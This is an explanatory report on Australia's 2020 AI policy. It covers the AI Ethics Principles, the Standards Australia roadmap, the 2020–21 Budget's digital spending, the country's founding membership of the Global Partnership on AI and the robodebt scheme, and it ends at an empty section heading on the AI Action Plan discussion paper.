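# Australian AI policy in 2020: the standards roadmap, the Global Partnership on AI and the AI Action Plan discussion paper

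## What was Australia's AI policy before 2020, and how did the pandemic change it?

On 12 March 2020 Standards Australia published a roadmap for Australia's part in writing standards on artificial intelligence (AI). Standards Australia is an independent not-for-profit that represents the country in the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. On 15 June Australia became a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum of governments and experts. On 29 October the federal Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources released a discussion paper, *An AI Action Plan for all Australians* (2020), which called for views on a future national AI plan.

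Before 2020, Australia had no law specific to AI and no national AI plan. It had a small funding package from 2018, voluntary ethics principles and a few research grants. The industry department ("the department"), under its minister Karen Andrews, was in charge of AI policy. Much of the thinking came from Data61, the data and digital research arm of CSIRO, the national science agency. Standards Australia sits outside government, but the federal government funded its AI work.

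### The 2018 package and its three reports

In the May 2018 Budget, the government set aside A$29.9 million over four years to strengthen Australia's capability in AI, including machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data. According to CIO's *Budget 2018*, most of the money was to go through the Cooperative Research Centres program, which funds joint work by companies and researchers. The department later counted 14 industry-led projects. One used drones and AI to collect data in underground mines, another applied image recognition to brain aneurysms, and a third built a digital stethoscope for real-time diagnosis. The package also covered PhD scholarships at Data61 and teaching material for schools.

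The package was small, at A$7.5 million a year. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quoted a critic who noted that South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, India and China had all recently committed far more. The package was also small compared with Australia's ordinary research funding. The Australian Research Council had put over A$170 million into AI across ten years, or about A$17 million a year, and CSIRO announced a A$19 million AI and machine learning program in 2019. The package added three policy reports: a standards roadmap, an ethics framework and a technology roadmap.

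Standards Australia began work on the standards roadmap in 2019 with a consultation paper and delivered the roadmap in March 2020. ChannelNews' *Standards Australia Probes AI* described the paper as the start of a national consultation in the capital cities. Standards are published specifications or procedures that experts agree on by consensus, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

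Data61 wrote the other two. Its ethics discussion paper came out in April 2019 and drew more than 140 submissions. Its technology roadmap, released that November at Techtonic, a national AI summit in Canberra, covered areas where Australia might have an advantage. In *AI the next frontier to solving national challenges*, Andrews named the roadmap's three areas: health, aged care and disability services; towns, cities and infrastructure; and natural resources, including farming and fisheries. At that point, four months before the pandemic, she wanted AI to help with drought, energy stability and health.

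### The AI Ethics Principles

The most concrete product of the package was the set of eight AI Ethics Principles that the government published on 7 November 2019. They are:

- human, social and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values, which cover human rights, diversity and individual autonomy
- fairness, meaning systems that are inclusive and accessible and do not unfairly discriminate
- privacy protection and security
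- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability, the ability of people to challenge what an AI system has done
- accountability

Information Age noted at the time that Data61's April draft had stated more directly that AI systems should produce net benefits, do no harm and comply with regulation.

In *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, Andrews called the principles voluntary and a complement to existing obligations. Five companies signed up to test them at the launch: National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and the AI company Flamingo AI. Insurance Australia Group had joined by October 2020. All six were businesses, though the government had also written the principles for its own agencies.

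Paul Shetler, a former head of the federal Digital Transformation Office, told InnovationAus that the launch was a public relations exercise and would not change what companies did. The pilots did little to rebut his criticism. A year later, the department described feedback that would help it write guidance on applying the principles, which is well short of a change in company practice, such as a bank altering a credit model. The principles did last, however. The government did not publish simpler guidance for industry until October 2025, and this guidance "evolves" the eight principles, according to the updated version of the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019).

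### How AI became part of the recovery

Ministers used two phrases when discussing AI in 2020, "technology led recovery" and "leading digital economy by 2030". The 2030 goal predates the pandemic. Prime Minister Scott Morrison set it out on 21 November 2019 in his *Speech, Business Council Of Australia Annual Dinner* (2019), when he still expected a budget surplus and his economic worries were drought, trade tensions and slow global growth.

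Morrison's argument then was about productivity in ordinary firms. The average small business spent around A$5,000 a year on technology, less than one per cent of its revenue, and those that invested most in digital tools grew faster than those that invested least. He wanted the local plumber and the small manufacturer to use existing tools, and he did not aim to build another Silicon Valley. To this end he created a Digital Technology Taskforce in his own department, Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), and early in 2020 the government gave it a 14-member advisory committee. Riley, in *PM&C names digital advisory board*, found that large technology companies and big business were heavily represented, while only two members came directly from the local technology sector.

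The economic case for digital technology therefore predated the pandemic. When Andrews launched the AI ethics principles in November 2019, she was already presenting AI as a source of jobs and part of the government's economic plan. The pandemic made this case more urgent and added a new problem to solve with the technology.

The shift was visible by May 2020. On 15 May, Andrews convened a video meeting of state and federal ministers for the digital economy. OpenGov Asia reported that the use of AI was among the issues they resolved to tackle. Businesses had moved online quickly, and the ministers agreed that recovery depended on the country's ability to "capture and sustain this step change". According to FST Media's summary, their communique contained few policy details; on AI, it mentioned a map of the country's capabilities in AI and autonomous systems. In *Karen Andrews on tech supply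 chains*, an interview with Riley that year, Andrews predicted a recovery led by industry and supported by science and technology. CSIRO, whose own revenue the pandemic was cutting, made much the same case for science and technology in *COVID-19*, its 2020 report on recovery and resilience.

Morrison then linked the recovery to his 2030 goal. On 29 September he and the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, announced nearly A$800 million of digital measures as part of the economic recovery plan. On 21 October, in his *Speech* (2020) to an e-commerce summit, he described the year's gains as a "springboard" to 2030 and cited a McKinsey estimate that Australia had moved five years ahead in digital adoption in about eight weeks. He said Australia had only to be the best at adopting technology. He mentioned AI once, in a list of subjects covered by a digital trade agreement with Singapore. Two days later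 the communications minister, Paul Fletcher (2020), acknowledged that the government had held the 2030 aspiration "for some time" and defended it on productivity grounds, as Morrison first had.

AI was the last addition to an economic story that the Prime Minister had been telling for almost a year with hardly a mention of it. In the foreword to the discussion paper of 29 October, the department wrote that AI could be a critical part of a "technology led recovery" and called the coming AI Action Plan a key component of the 2030 vision. The fit was a little awkward because Morrison, as Brookes observed in *Govt to 'go further' on digital in budget*, framed the 2030 challenge as one of access to and consumption of technology, rather than innovation. A government that mainly wants firms to buy and use software has a reason to promote AI tools, but much less reason to pay for AI research.

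### What the 2020–21 Budget paid for

The Digital Business Plan, announced in September, was worth A$796.5 million over four years. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Budget Measures* (2020), the 6 October Budget paper that itemises new spending decisions, has the full breakdown.

| Item | A$ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Moving business registers to one modern platform | 419.9 | four years |
| Digital Identity, for access to government services online | 256.6 | two years |
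| Consumer Data Right | 28.6 | 2020–21 |
| 5G testbeds and trials | 22.1 | three years |
| Digital advice for small businesses | 19.2 | 2020–21 |
| Technology for regulatory compliance ("regtech") | 11.4 | four years |
| Support for financial technology start-ups abroad | 9.6 | four years |
| Radio spectrum for 5G | 7.2 | two years |
| Blockchain pilots | 6.9 | two years |
| International standard-setting | 6.0 | three years |
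| Electronic invoicing | 3.6 | two years |
| Digital readiness tool and training for business leaders | 3.0 | four years |
| Digital Skills Finder website | 2.5 | 2020–21 |
| Review of the payments system, from existing Treasury funds | 0.5 | 2020–21 |

No item in the plan mentions AI, and neither does the press release that launched it, *Digital Business Plan to Drive Australia's Economic Recovery* (Morrison, 2020). Blockchain and electronic invoicing each had a separate line.

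Two government computer systems, digital identity and the business registers, took 85 per cent of the plan's money. HR Career's *Digital boost outlined* put their combined funding at over A$676 million, which matches the Budget paper, where the two lines add up to A$676.5 million.

The headline also overstates the new spending. The government had already provided for the A$419.9 million for the registers before this Budget, so the plan's payments table totals only A$376.6 million, the full total minus that amount. About two-thirds of this went to Digital Identity, leaving A$120 million for everything else in the plan, from 5G to small-business advice.

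The standards funding is the part of the plan that comes closest to AI policy, though it isn't labelled as such. Morrison's release put it at A$5.9 million "to boost Australia's influence on international standards", and the Budget paper rounds it to A$6.0 million over three years. That purpose matched Standards Australia's March roadmap, which had argued for a stronger Australian voice in AI standards. But the Budget line covers international standards in general and helping businesses apply them, with nothing reserved for AI. It also makes up less than one per cent of the plan's funding.

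The clearest AI spending was in a A$1 billion package to support universities through the pandemic. It included A$20 million over four years from the education department to set up a Centre for Augmented Reasoning at the University of Adelaide, with the stated aim of improving the application of machine learning in Australia. According to the university's *$20M to Establish Centre for Augmented Reasoning at AIML*, augmented reasoning combines the pattern-learning of ordinary machine learning with an ability to reason. Anton van den Hengel, who directed the university's machine learning institute, hoped for computers that people could instruct in natural conversation and that could explain their recommendations. The centre was to award research grants and PhD scholarships, help bring results to market and raise public understanding of AI.

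Three weeks after the Budget, the department described all this as "building the foundations for AI development and adoption in Australia". It listed the Digital Business Plan first, followed by the A$1.5 billion Modern Manufacturing Strategy, digital infrastructure, public data, education and apprenticeships, university research and support for women in science and technology careers. Some of the money appears twice, because Digital Identity, the 5G trials and the Consumer Data Right have separate entries although the A$800 million already included them.

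The Adelaide centre was the only item on the list whose purpose was AI. Public data was the next most relevant, since machine learning needs data and developers can use open geological or road-safety records. The Consumer Data Right was less relevant. It gives customers control over the data that companies hold on them, and Morrison had promoted it as a way to compare providers and switch. Digital Identity involved AI in a narrow sense, because part of the money was for biometric verification and the department's description of AI includes facial recognition. This made the government a user of AI but did little to help anyone else build or adopt it. In *2020-21 Budget*, Andrews described the manufacturing strategy as a way for manufacturers to scale up and compete internationally, and the department's list added "including through the use of AI". The business registers, the largest line in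 the plan, have no evident connection with AI.

The word "foundations" can reasonably be defended. Andrew Stevens, who chaired the advisory body Innovation and Science Australia, said early in 2020 that fewer than six per cent of Australian businesses reported spending anything on research and development, and fewer than a third on innovation of any kind. A firm that keeps its records on paper has no digital data for a model to use, and would probably benefit more from a digital adviser than from an AI grant. But the same argument would justify the same spending if AI did not exist, and the two largest projects continued work already under way. The department's 2020 list included A$20 million meant for AI, less than the A$29.9 million of 2018. The larger commitment came in the May 2021 Budget. Porter's *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence* announced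 A$124.1 million to back the finished plan.

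## What did the AI Standards Roadmap recommend, and what came of it?

When Standards Australia published its roadmap on 12 March 2020, the AI Ethics Principles were too general for anyone to audit. Standards could partly fix this by turning a broad aim such as accountability into procedures that an outsider can check. But standards are voluntary by default, so the case for the roadmap depends on how they come to govern what companies do.

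### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Standards Australia's *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the consultation paper that preceded the roadmap, places standards on a six-level scale of government intervention.

| Level | Role of a standard | Must a company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| No action | None | No |
| Non-regulatory measures, such as an information program | None | No |
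| Self-regulation | An industry adopts a standard or code by choice | No |
| Quasi-regulation | Government endorses a standard | No |
| Co-regulation | A regulation refers to a standard, or "calls it up" | Yes |
| Law | Legislation sets the rule itself | Yes |

Under co-regulation, a standard becomes binding without any change to its text, because a regulation requires people to follow it. For example, if a health regulation required hospitals to run diagnostic AI under a named standard, a hospital that ignored the standard would be breaking the regulation. Australian governments often refer to standards in legislation.

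A standard lower on the scale can also have force. A bank, for example, can write one into its contracts with software suppliers. Standards Australia also noted that standards might help to separate reasonable from negligent practice, so a court could judge a company's conduct against a standard the company never signed up to.

The 2019 consultation paper used the term "co-regulation" loosely, applying it to international standards in general because industry, governments and civil society all help to write them. On the paper's own scale, though, an international standard that no Australian regulation mentions is self-regulation. Only Australian lawmakers and regulators can make an international standard compulsory in Australia.

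### From an Australian committee to an international vote

ISO and IEC created SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, in 2017. By June 2019 it had listed 12 projects on subjects such as terminology, risk management, bias and the robustness of neural networks. Seven of the 12 were technical reports, which give information but set no requirements.

Standards Australia formed a mirror committee, IT-043, in late 2018 to decide Australia's position on SC 42's work. Its members came from government, industry and universities. Consumers also have a seat, according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Artificial intelligence*. Australia has a vote as a participating member of SC 42. New Zealand was only an observer in 2019.

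Suppose SC 42 members vote on a draft that defines personal information more narrowly than Australia's Privacy Act does. The national privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, wanted to avoid this kind of conflict. Its 2019 submission, *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, asked for AI standards to be consistent with Australian definitions of personal and sensitive information.

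A member of IT-043 raises the problem, and the committee agrees to vote against the draft unless the definition changes. Standards Australia then files the vote with technical reasons and replacement wording, because ISO and IEC do not count a "no" vote without reasons. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 countries vote, eight "no" votes stop it. Australia therefore needs seven allies or must persuade the drafters to accept its wording. Persuasion is usually easier, and it requires experts at the meetings while the text can still be changed.

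### The 2019 consultation

Standards Australia held round tables in Canberra, Adelaide, Brisbane, Perth, Melbourne and Sydney in June and July 2019, and took written responses until 31 July. It asked nine questions. Some were very broad, such as where Australia's competitive advantage in AI lay. More usefully, it asked whether Australia should write its own standards or work on international ones, and whether standards should deal with governance, management systems or technical matters such as security. It also asked what standards would cost and what would happen if Australia did nothing.

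The 2019 consultation paper covered possible uses of AI in five sectors: agriculture, human services, finance, transport, and mining, oil and gas. Its example from human services was predictive modelling to assess risks to children. Standards Australia listed the issues as biased data, consent to the use of data, and people's recourse against decisions, and suggested a management system standard to oversee such models. The roadmap later proposed a standard of this kind for AI in general.

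The roadmap was due in September 2019 but came out almost six months late, a day after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Some of the text must have been written after the deadline, because the introduction quotes a speech Prime Minister Scott Morrison gave on 3 October. *Australian AI Standards Roadmap*, an online summary, records that Morrison wanted Australia to play a more active part in setting global standards and not "leave it to others".

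### What the roadmap recommended

The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources commissioned the 42-page roadmap and later summarised its recommendations under four goals. Most of the public detail on individual measures comes from press coverage of the launch.

- To influence AI standards globally, the federal government should nominate experts, the mirror committee should bring in more sectors, and Australia should cooperate more with leading countries.
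- To make Australian businesses more competitive in responsible AI, the country should harmonise privacy standards and streamline requirements in areas such as privacy risk management.
- To make standards inclusive and fair, Australians should take their concerns about inclusion to the mirror committee.
- To share best practice, Australia should build up its capacity to design, deploy and evaluate AI systems.

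The roadmap also proposed a management system standard for AI. According to Investing News Network's *Australia Urged to Play Bigger Role in Global AI Standards*, it asked the government to support a "security-by-design initiative", which would use standards already in the market to build protection into products from the start.

According to *Australian AI Standards Roadmap*, the roadmap's final sections assigned responsibility for carrying out the recommendations. The launch coverage describes the federal government as responsible for most of the work and mentions no deadlines. The government had paid for the advice but had not promised to follow it. The OECD's *Standards Australia* (2025), an entry in its register of AI policies, lists the roadmap as non-binding and complete.

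The proposal to widen the mirror committee responded to a lack of proper representation from agriculture and resources, which Sadler reported in *An Aussie voice in AI standards*. Data61 had already identified both industries as promising fields for Australian AI, so Australia had a strong claim to be heard on them.

The privacy proposal was mainly about the cost to companies of complying with a different privacy law in each country where they operate. With a common standard, a company can run one set of controls and show how they meet each law. Bushell-Embling (2020), in *Standards Australia publishes AI roadmap*, also presented harmonised privacy standards as an answer to public worries about personal data. The standards could help with both, but making compliance cheaper does not by itself give consumers new rights.

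A management system standard requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, review results and correct failures. An auditor can then check whether it has done so. ISO already had such standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Certification shows that someone in the organisation is responsible for checking its models, but it is only weak evidence that a particular model is accurate or fair.

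In the launch release from Standards Australia (2020), Lee Hickin, Microsoft Australia's chief technology officer, welcomed the privacy work and the management system proposal. Common rules suit Microsoft because it sells the same software in many countries.

### Should an importer of AI be a "maker" of standards?

The roadmap's central argument was that Australians should be "makers" of standards and not just "takers". Australia buys much of its AI from abroad, often off the shelf. Foreign developers build to international standards if they build to any, so the people who write those standards help shape the products Australians will use. SC 42 was still young, and a country that joined early could influence the basic definitions that later standards would depend on.

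The department took up the argument in its October 2020 discussion paper and made it more political. It wrote that AI systems carry the values of their creators, so a net importer of technology "cannot be a passive importer". The Human Rights Commissioner, Ed Santow, had been more optimistic at the launch of the roadmap. Standards Australia's *AI* (2020) quotes his advice to "carve out a niche" by innovating in line with liberal democratic values.

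Standards Australia also made a weaker argument based on trade. It said that standards or technical regulations affect up to 80 per cent of global trade, worth US$4 trillion a year. That figure does not measure trade in AI, and the 2019 consultation paper took it from an OECD paper published in 1999. Standards still matter to trade, because a product that fails a foreign market's technical rules is hard to sell there.

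A bigger problem is that importers can benefit from a common standard without having written it. If suppliers in the United States, Europe and Japan all follow the same standard, an Australian buyer gets compatible products and a way to compare them. Ai Group, an employers' association, wanted the federal government to represent industry in global forums, but its stated aim in *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2020) was international consistency. Helping to write a standard matters most where Australia's needs differ from those of other countries, as they might over privacy definitions or conditions on farms and mines. That is a good reason to take part in selected projects, but a less convincing one for trying to lead the whole field.

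A standard has no effect if suppliers ignore it. An Australian hospital or bank can insist on compliance when it buys a system, but a household using a free app cannot. The Consumers' Federation of Australia, citing research by Consumers International, noted that consumers already found it hard to get recourse when AI products went wrong. A voluntary standard does little to fix that problem unless a regulator requires compliance with it.

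Standards also cost money to use and to write. Standards Australia's 39-page *AS 5409:2024* (2024), on the life cycle of AI systems, sells for A$177.61. A bank can easily afford that, but a small company may need several such documents and someone to interpret them. Taking part in writing standards costs more, because committee work takes staff time and international meetings involve travel. The government later set aside A$5.9 million for international standards, but that had to cover every field.

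Australia was also competing for influence with much larger countries and companies. NIST (2019), the United States standards agency, published a plan for federal involvement in AI standards two months after the Australian consultation opened. NIST said American leadership in AI depended on an "active and purpose-driven role" for the federal government. China had called standards critical to its industrial development in a 2018 white paper. Australia's 2019 consultation paper gave two pages to the AI principles and products of Google and Microsoft, and gave no Australian company as much space.

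Each country has one vote, which limits the formal power of large states. This limits large companies less, because they can put staff on the mirror committees of several countries at once. Australia's realistic role was to supply good experts and find allies on particular points, so the roadmap's most practical recommendations were to nominate experts and fill the gaps in the committee.

### The results, and how far the roadmap caused them

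The recommendation that most closely matches a later result concerns privacy. In February 2022 Standards Australia published *AS 27701:2022*, its version of the international standard for managing privacy information, with two added appendices. Standards Australia's *AS 27701 the PIMS standard you can't afford to ignore* explains that annexes map the standard's controls to Australian and New Zealand privacy law, which is close to what harmonisation would require.

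The roadmap probably helped, but the original standard, which ISO and IEC had published in 2019, was an obvious candidate for adoption. GovTech Review's *Standards set the scene for securing data* treats the discussions about adopting it as part of Standards Australia's general work on data security, alongside smart cities and other fields. Without the roadmap, an Australian edition might have come later or lacked the local appendices.

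The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management system standard for AI, published in December 2023. Australia adopted it unchanged on 16 February 2024 as *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024). It sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system. Standards Australia's chief operations officer, Kareen Riley-Takos, called its publication "the first step" in helping organisations use AI responsibly.

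The 2019 consultation paper suggested a management system standard for one use of AI when SC 42 had none on its project list, and the roadmap extended the idea to AI as a whole. Australia is therefore one plausible source of the standard. But other countries and large companies had their own reasons to want it, and ISO already had similar standards for quality and security, so an AI version would very likely have emerged without the roadmap. Australia would probably have adopted it anyway, since its mirror committee predated the roadmap and Standards Australia already favoured adopting international standards.

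Some of the promotion that followed overstated the standard's legal role. Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event* reports that a Canadian bank had completed a trial certification using the draft and that a handbook for small businesses was on the way. But it wrongly says that the European Union's AI Act "mandates adherence" to standards like ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk uses. The Act sets legal requirements for high-risk systems, and companies can choose to follow designated European standards to show that they have met them. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may help a company prepare, but it does not prove compliance with European law.

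IT-043 has kept adopting SC 42's standards. It adopted the life-cycle standard in June 2024 and *AS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), on assessing how AI systems affect people and societies, in September 2025. Both are identical to the international texts. This could mean that Australia takes what others write, or that its experts had already secured the wording they wanted. The published standards would look the same in either case, so the number of adoptions is poor evidence that Australia became a "maker".

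Appointments and meetings provide somewhat better evidence of influence. In February 2024 the federal government appointed Aurélie Jacquet, the mirror committee's chair, to an expert group advising on safeguards for high-risk AI, according to ProcessOnline's *Government announces AI expert group*. In October 2025 Standards Australia hosted SC 42's plenary in Sydney, the first held in Australia. Shortly before the meeting, Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts from around the world. Hosting shows that Australia was an active and trusted member seven years after it formed the mirror committee, but not whose proposals the other members accepted.

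Standards Australia itself was unsure that the roadmap had done enough. The roadmap's "litmus test" was whether industry, community groups, universities and government would join in carrying out its recommendations. In July 2022, Standards Australia's *New report a call to arms for industry, government* (2022) warned that Australia risked losing ground unless government, industry and standards setters worked together to fill gaps in standards for AI and other technologies. The first recommendation of the report it announced, *Data and Digital Standards Landscape*, was to keep giving priority to international standards work, which had been the roadmap's main request two years earlier.

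The federal government has given ISO/IEC 42001 some official standing but no legal force. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, as it is now called, lists the Australian edition among the sources for its Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the government announced plans for national AI standards in August 2026. Australian companies will have to comply with those standards if regulations incorporate them.

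## What did Australia gain and commit to by joining the Global Partnership on AI?

GPAI offered Australia a different kind of influence from its vote on international standards, because GPAI makes no rules. Its experts carry out projects and publish reports.

### From a G7 proposal to a partnership

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began as a plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced before the 2018 G7 summit. Canada and France published the panel's mandate that December. The panel had become the Global Partnership by the Biarritz summit of August 2019, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. In May 2020, G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch it.

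The United States was the last G7 member to join, because the Trump administration feared that regulation would slow AI down. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group Seen As A Counter* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American chief technology officer, justified the change of mind by pointing to the use of AI by China, which was not a member.

GPAI's founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, which had yet to complete its formal accession. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is dated 15 June. The department's discussion paper wrongly dates the founding to July, and the Australian minister's press release omits Mexico from the list of founders.

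The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. Another centre, at the French computer science institute Inria in Paris, supported the other two. The OECD hosts the secretariat in Paris, and a council of ministers sets the overall direction.

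Canada hosted the first plenary in December 2020. More than 200 experts took part, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

### What members promised

In the joint statement, the founders committed to supporting "the responsible and human-centric development and use of AI", consistent with human rights, fundamental freedoms and their shared democratic values. They also agreed to work with other interested countries. The statement contains no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties. It refers to the OECD's Recommendation on AI for detail. Australia had endorsed that recommendation as an OECD member in 2019, so the pledge added almost nothing to what the government had said before.

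Australia's membership of GPAI was not legally binding. Under the partnership's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the revised version that members approved in Tokyo, membership creates no "legally binding rights or obligations" in domestic or international law. GPAI still expects members to pay equal shares of the secretariat's budget, and ministers can expel a member by a two-thirds vote if a review finds that it has not lived up to the shared values. A member can leave at any time by sending a letter.

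In the Australian Government's *Australia joins global partnership on artificial intelligence*, industry minister Karen Andrews said joining would give Australia "a seat at the table" in guiding the development of AI, let it showcase its achievements, and open up international partnerships that would strengthen its capability at home.

GPAI membership let the Australian government help choose the themes that experts worked on and get to know its counterparts in other countries. Press coverage of the announcement also described membership as a seat for global standards setting, but GPAI does not set standards. Its 2022 terms limit it to applying AI and putting existing principles into practice, rather than "developing high-level AI norms or policy", and exclude national defence. A government that wanted to change the wording of a standard still had to go through SC 42.

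### The five Australian experts

Andrews announced five nominees, and between them they covered all four working groups and a subgroup on COVID-19.

| Expert | Institution in 2020 | GPAI group | What the group had produced by December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Bell | Australian National University | Responsible AI | A review of 30 promising initiatives and plans for five committees |
| Enrico Coiera | Macquarie University | AI and Pandemic Response, a subgroup of Responsible AI | A catalogue and assessment of COVID-19 projects |
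| Elanor Huntington | Australian National University | Future of Work | An initial study of 53 uses of AI in workplaces |
| Toby Walsh | University of New South Wales and Data61 | Innovation and Commercialisation | A report on business models and barriers to adoption |
| Paul Dalby | Australian Institute for Machine Learning | Data Governance | A framework for later projects and a study of the role of data in AI |

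GPAI's experts take part as individuals and do not represent their countries. Each of the 2020 reports includes a disclaimer saying this, so the findings did not commit Australia to anything. No Australian co-chaired a group.

The founders had made COVID-19 the short-term priority, so Coiera's subgroup was the most urgent of the five. It had 21 members and met four times between August and November 2020. It hired The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, to survey existing initiatives. The Future Society found 93, left out nine that were ethical frameworks or governance mechanisms, and scored the remaining 84 tools and platforms on relevance to pandemics, availability, adoption and feasibility. It shortlisted the 30 highest scorers and added six to fill gaps in coverage. It then examined all 36 through desk research, surveys and interviews with project leaders, according to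 GPAI's resulting report.

Many of the lessons were about obstacles. AI tools for reading chest scans relied on images mostly from the United States and Europe. A Mexican research institute had built a scanning tool but could not persuade local hospitals that it would reduce clinicians' workload. In Canada, a contact-tracing app called COVI ran into public distrust because it collected more sensitive data than most such apps.

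The Future Society's recommendations included a global framework for governing health data and a single web portal for pandemic research. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), 13 of the 21 members voted on them. The subgroup then chose to work on the data framework, public education about tools such as contact-tracing apps, and ways to support projects that could bring quicker relief.

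This overview of the field was useful but late. The Future Society delivered it on 23 November, more than eight months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The overview relied partly on what project leaders said about their own tools and did not test whether any of the tools improved patients' health. The subgroup continued, and by November 2021 it was a working group in its own right (GPAI, 2021).

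Bell's group was closest to Andrews's talk of responsible AI. Its co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Raja Chatila, a French roboticist. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) describes the five committees the group planned, on drug discovery, climate change, education, social media and governance. The governance committee might look at how to certify and audit AI systems, a question that Australia's AI Ethics Principles had left unanswered.

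Dalby's group commissioned its study of data from a consortium led by the University of Edinburgh. One recommendation, clearly relevant to Australia, calls for research into harms from data practices, with Indigenous data sovereignty as a priority. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim of Indigenous peoples to control data about themselves, and it can conflict with the push for open data that researchers generally favour. In GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020), the group also proposed guidelines on documenting datasets and sharing data across borders.

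The Future of Work group collected its 53 cases by questionnaire and interview. It looked for variety rather than a representative sample, and many of the answers came from people committed to developing AI. The cases therefore show what some employers were doing, but not how common it was or how workers in general felt about it. Huntington sat on a separate subgroup on training, which was still setting its priorities when GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020) came out.

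Walsh worked on new business models, such as charging customers by results or selling AI as a service. His group's most relevant finding for Australia was that most small and medium-sized companies had not adopted AI because they lacked the knowledge, staff, infrastructure and often the data. Scott Morrison had made a similar complaint about small businesses and digital technology in general. The group could not agree on whether the largest technology companies threatened competition.

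GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) also offers a small test of the "showcase" argument. It profiles 14 private-sector initiatives as examples for other countries, and none is Australian. Five are Japanese, and Singapore and India have one each.

### Robodebt

On 16 June, the day after the launch, Sadler wrote in *Australia joins global AI partnership* that it was unclear how membership could be reconciled with the government's own use of such technology. His example was robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The government had conceded that the scheme was unlawful and promised to repay more than A$700 million. Morrison had apologised in Parliament for the harm it caused four days before GPAI's launch.

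Robodebt compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with Tax Office records of their pay. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system spread the Tax Office figure evenly over the fortnights it covered. It treated that average as the person's actual earnings, even though benefits depend on income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The system averages the A$26,000 on her tax record over all 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It then flags her as having hidden income and been overpaid, although she reported everything correctly. She has to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

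Officials wrote robodebt's rule in advance, and a computer applied it by simple division. This was not machine learning, in which a system works out its own rule from data, for example by looking for patterns in past overpayments. Better data science would not have fixed robodebt, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight.

Saying that a pledge about AI had nothing to do with robodebt would therefore be a weak defence of the government. Robodebt arguably fits the OECD's definition of an AI system at the time, which GPAI's pandemic report used and which covered machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people. More importantly, the people robodebt harmed faced problems that responsible AI is supposed to prevent: they had trouble challenging an automated decision, and it was hard to hold anyone accountable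 for it. Contestability and accountability were both among the principles that the government had published seven months earlier.

The objection counts against Andrews's assurance that Australia was "committed to responsible and ethical use of AI", because robodebt, the government's best-known automated system, had just failed on those grounds. It does not show that Australia broke its pledge to GPAI, since the government had stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019 and the pledge was not enforceable. Andrews's release did not mention robodebt, and Sadler's article includes no government reply to the comparison.

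The criticism became stronger in July 2023, when a Royal Commission found that robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor and audit them, neither of which Australia had been required to establish when it joined GPAI. The government accepted those recommendations, at least in principle, that November.

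### The merger with the OECD, and what Australia got

By 2024 GPAI and the OECD were running overlapping AI programmes, and many of the same governments were paying for both. GPAI (2024) proposed combining the programmes to reduce costs and duplication, with every country in either group taking part on an equal footing. The merger took effect that July, and the new partnership kept the GPAI name.

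In 2026 the partnership has 46 member countries and the European Union, over 500 experts, and a third centre in Tokyo, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Its council met in New Delhi in February alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Australia is still a member. Joining is still cheap, at €20,000 a year. A new country must also endorse the OECD Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI, and be able to nominate experts.

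The merger also reduced the value of being a founder. All OECD members joined on equal terms, including Norway and Switzerland, which were not founders in 2020. Australia would have had the same membership from July 2024 even if it had not joined in 2020. Founding membership therefore gave it about four extra years as a member, including the period when GPAI was choosing its first projects.

The clearest benefit from those years is that five Australian researchers took part in international groups of roughly 20 to 30 people each. It is much harder to show that membership produced the partnerships Andrews had promised, or that it changed any Australian policy. The 2020 reports do not distinguish the Australians' contributions from their colleagues', and their recommendations were mostly for further work by GPAI itself. The researchers and their universities may have gained more from contacts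 made in the groups than from the reports, but such benefits rarely leave a public record.

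## What did the AI Action Plan discussion paper propose, and how did people respond?

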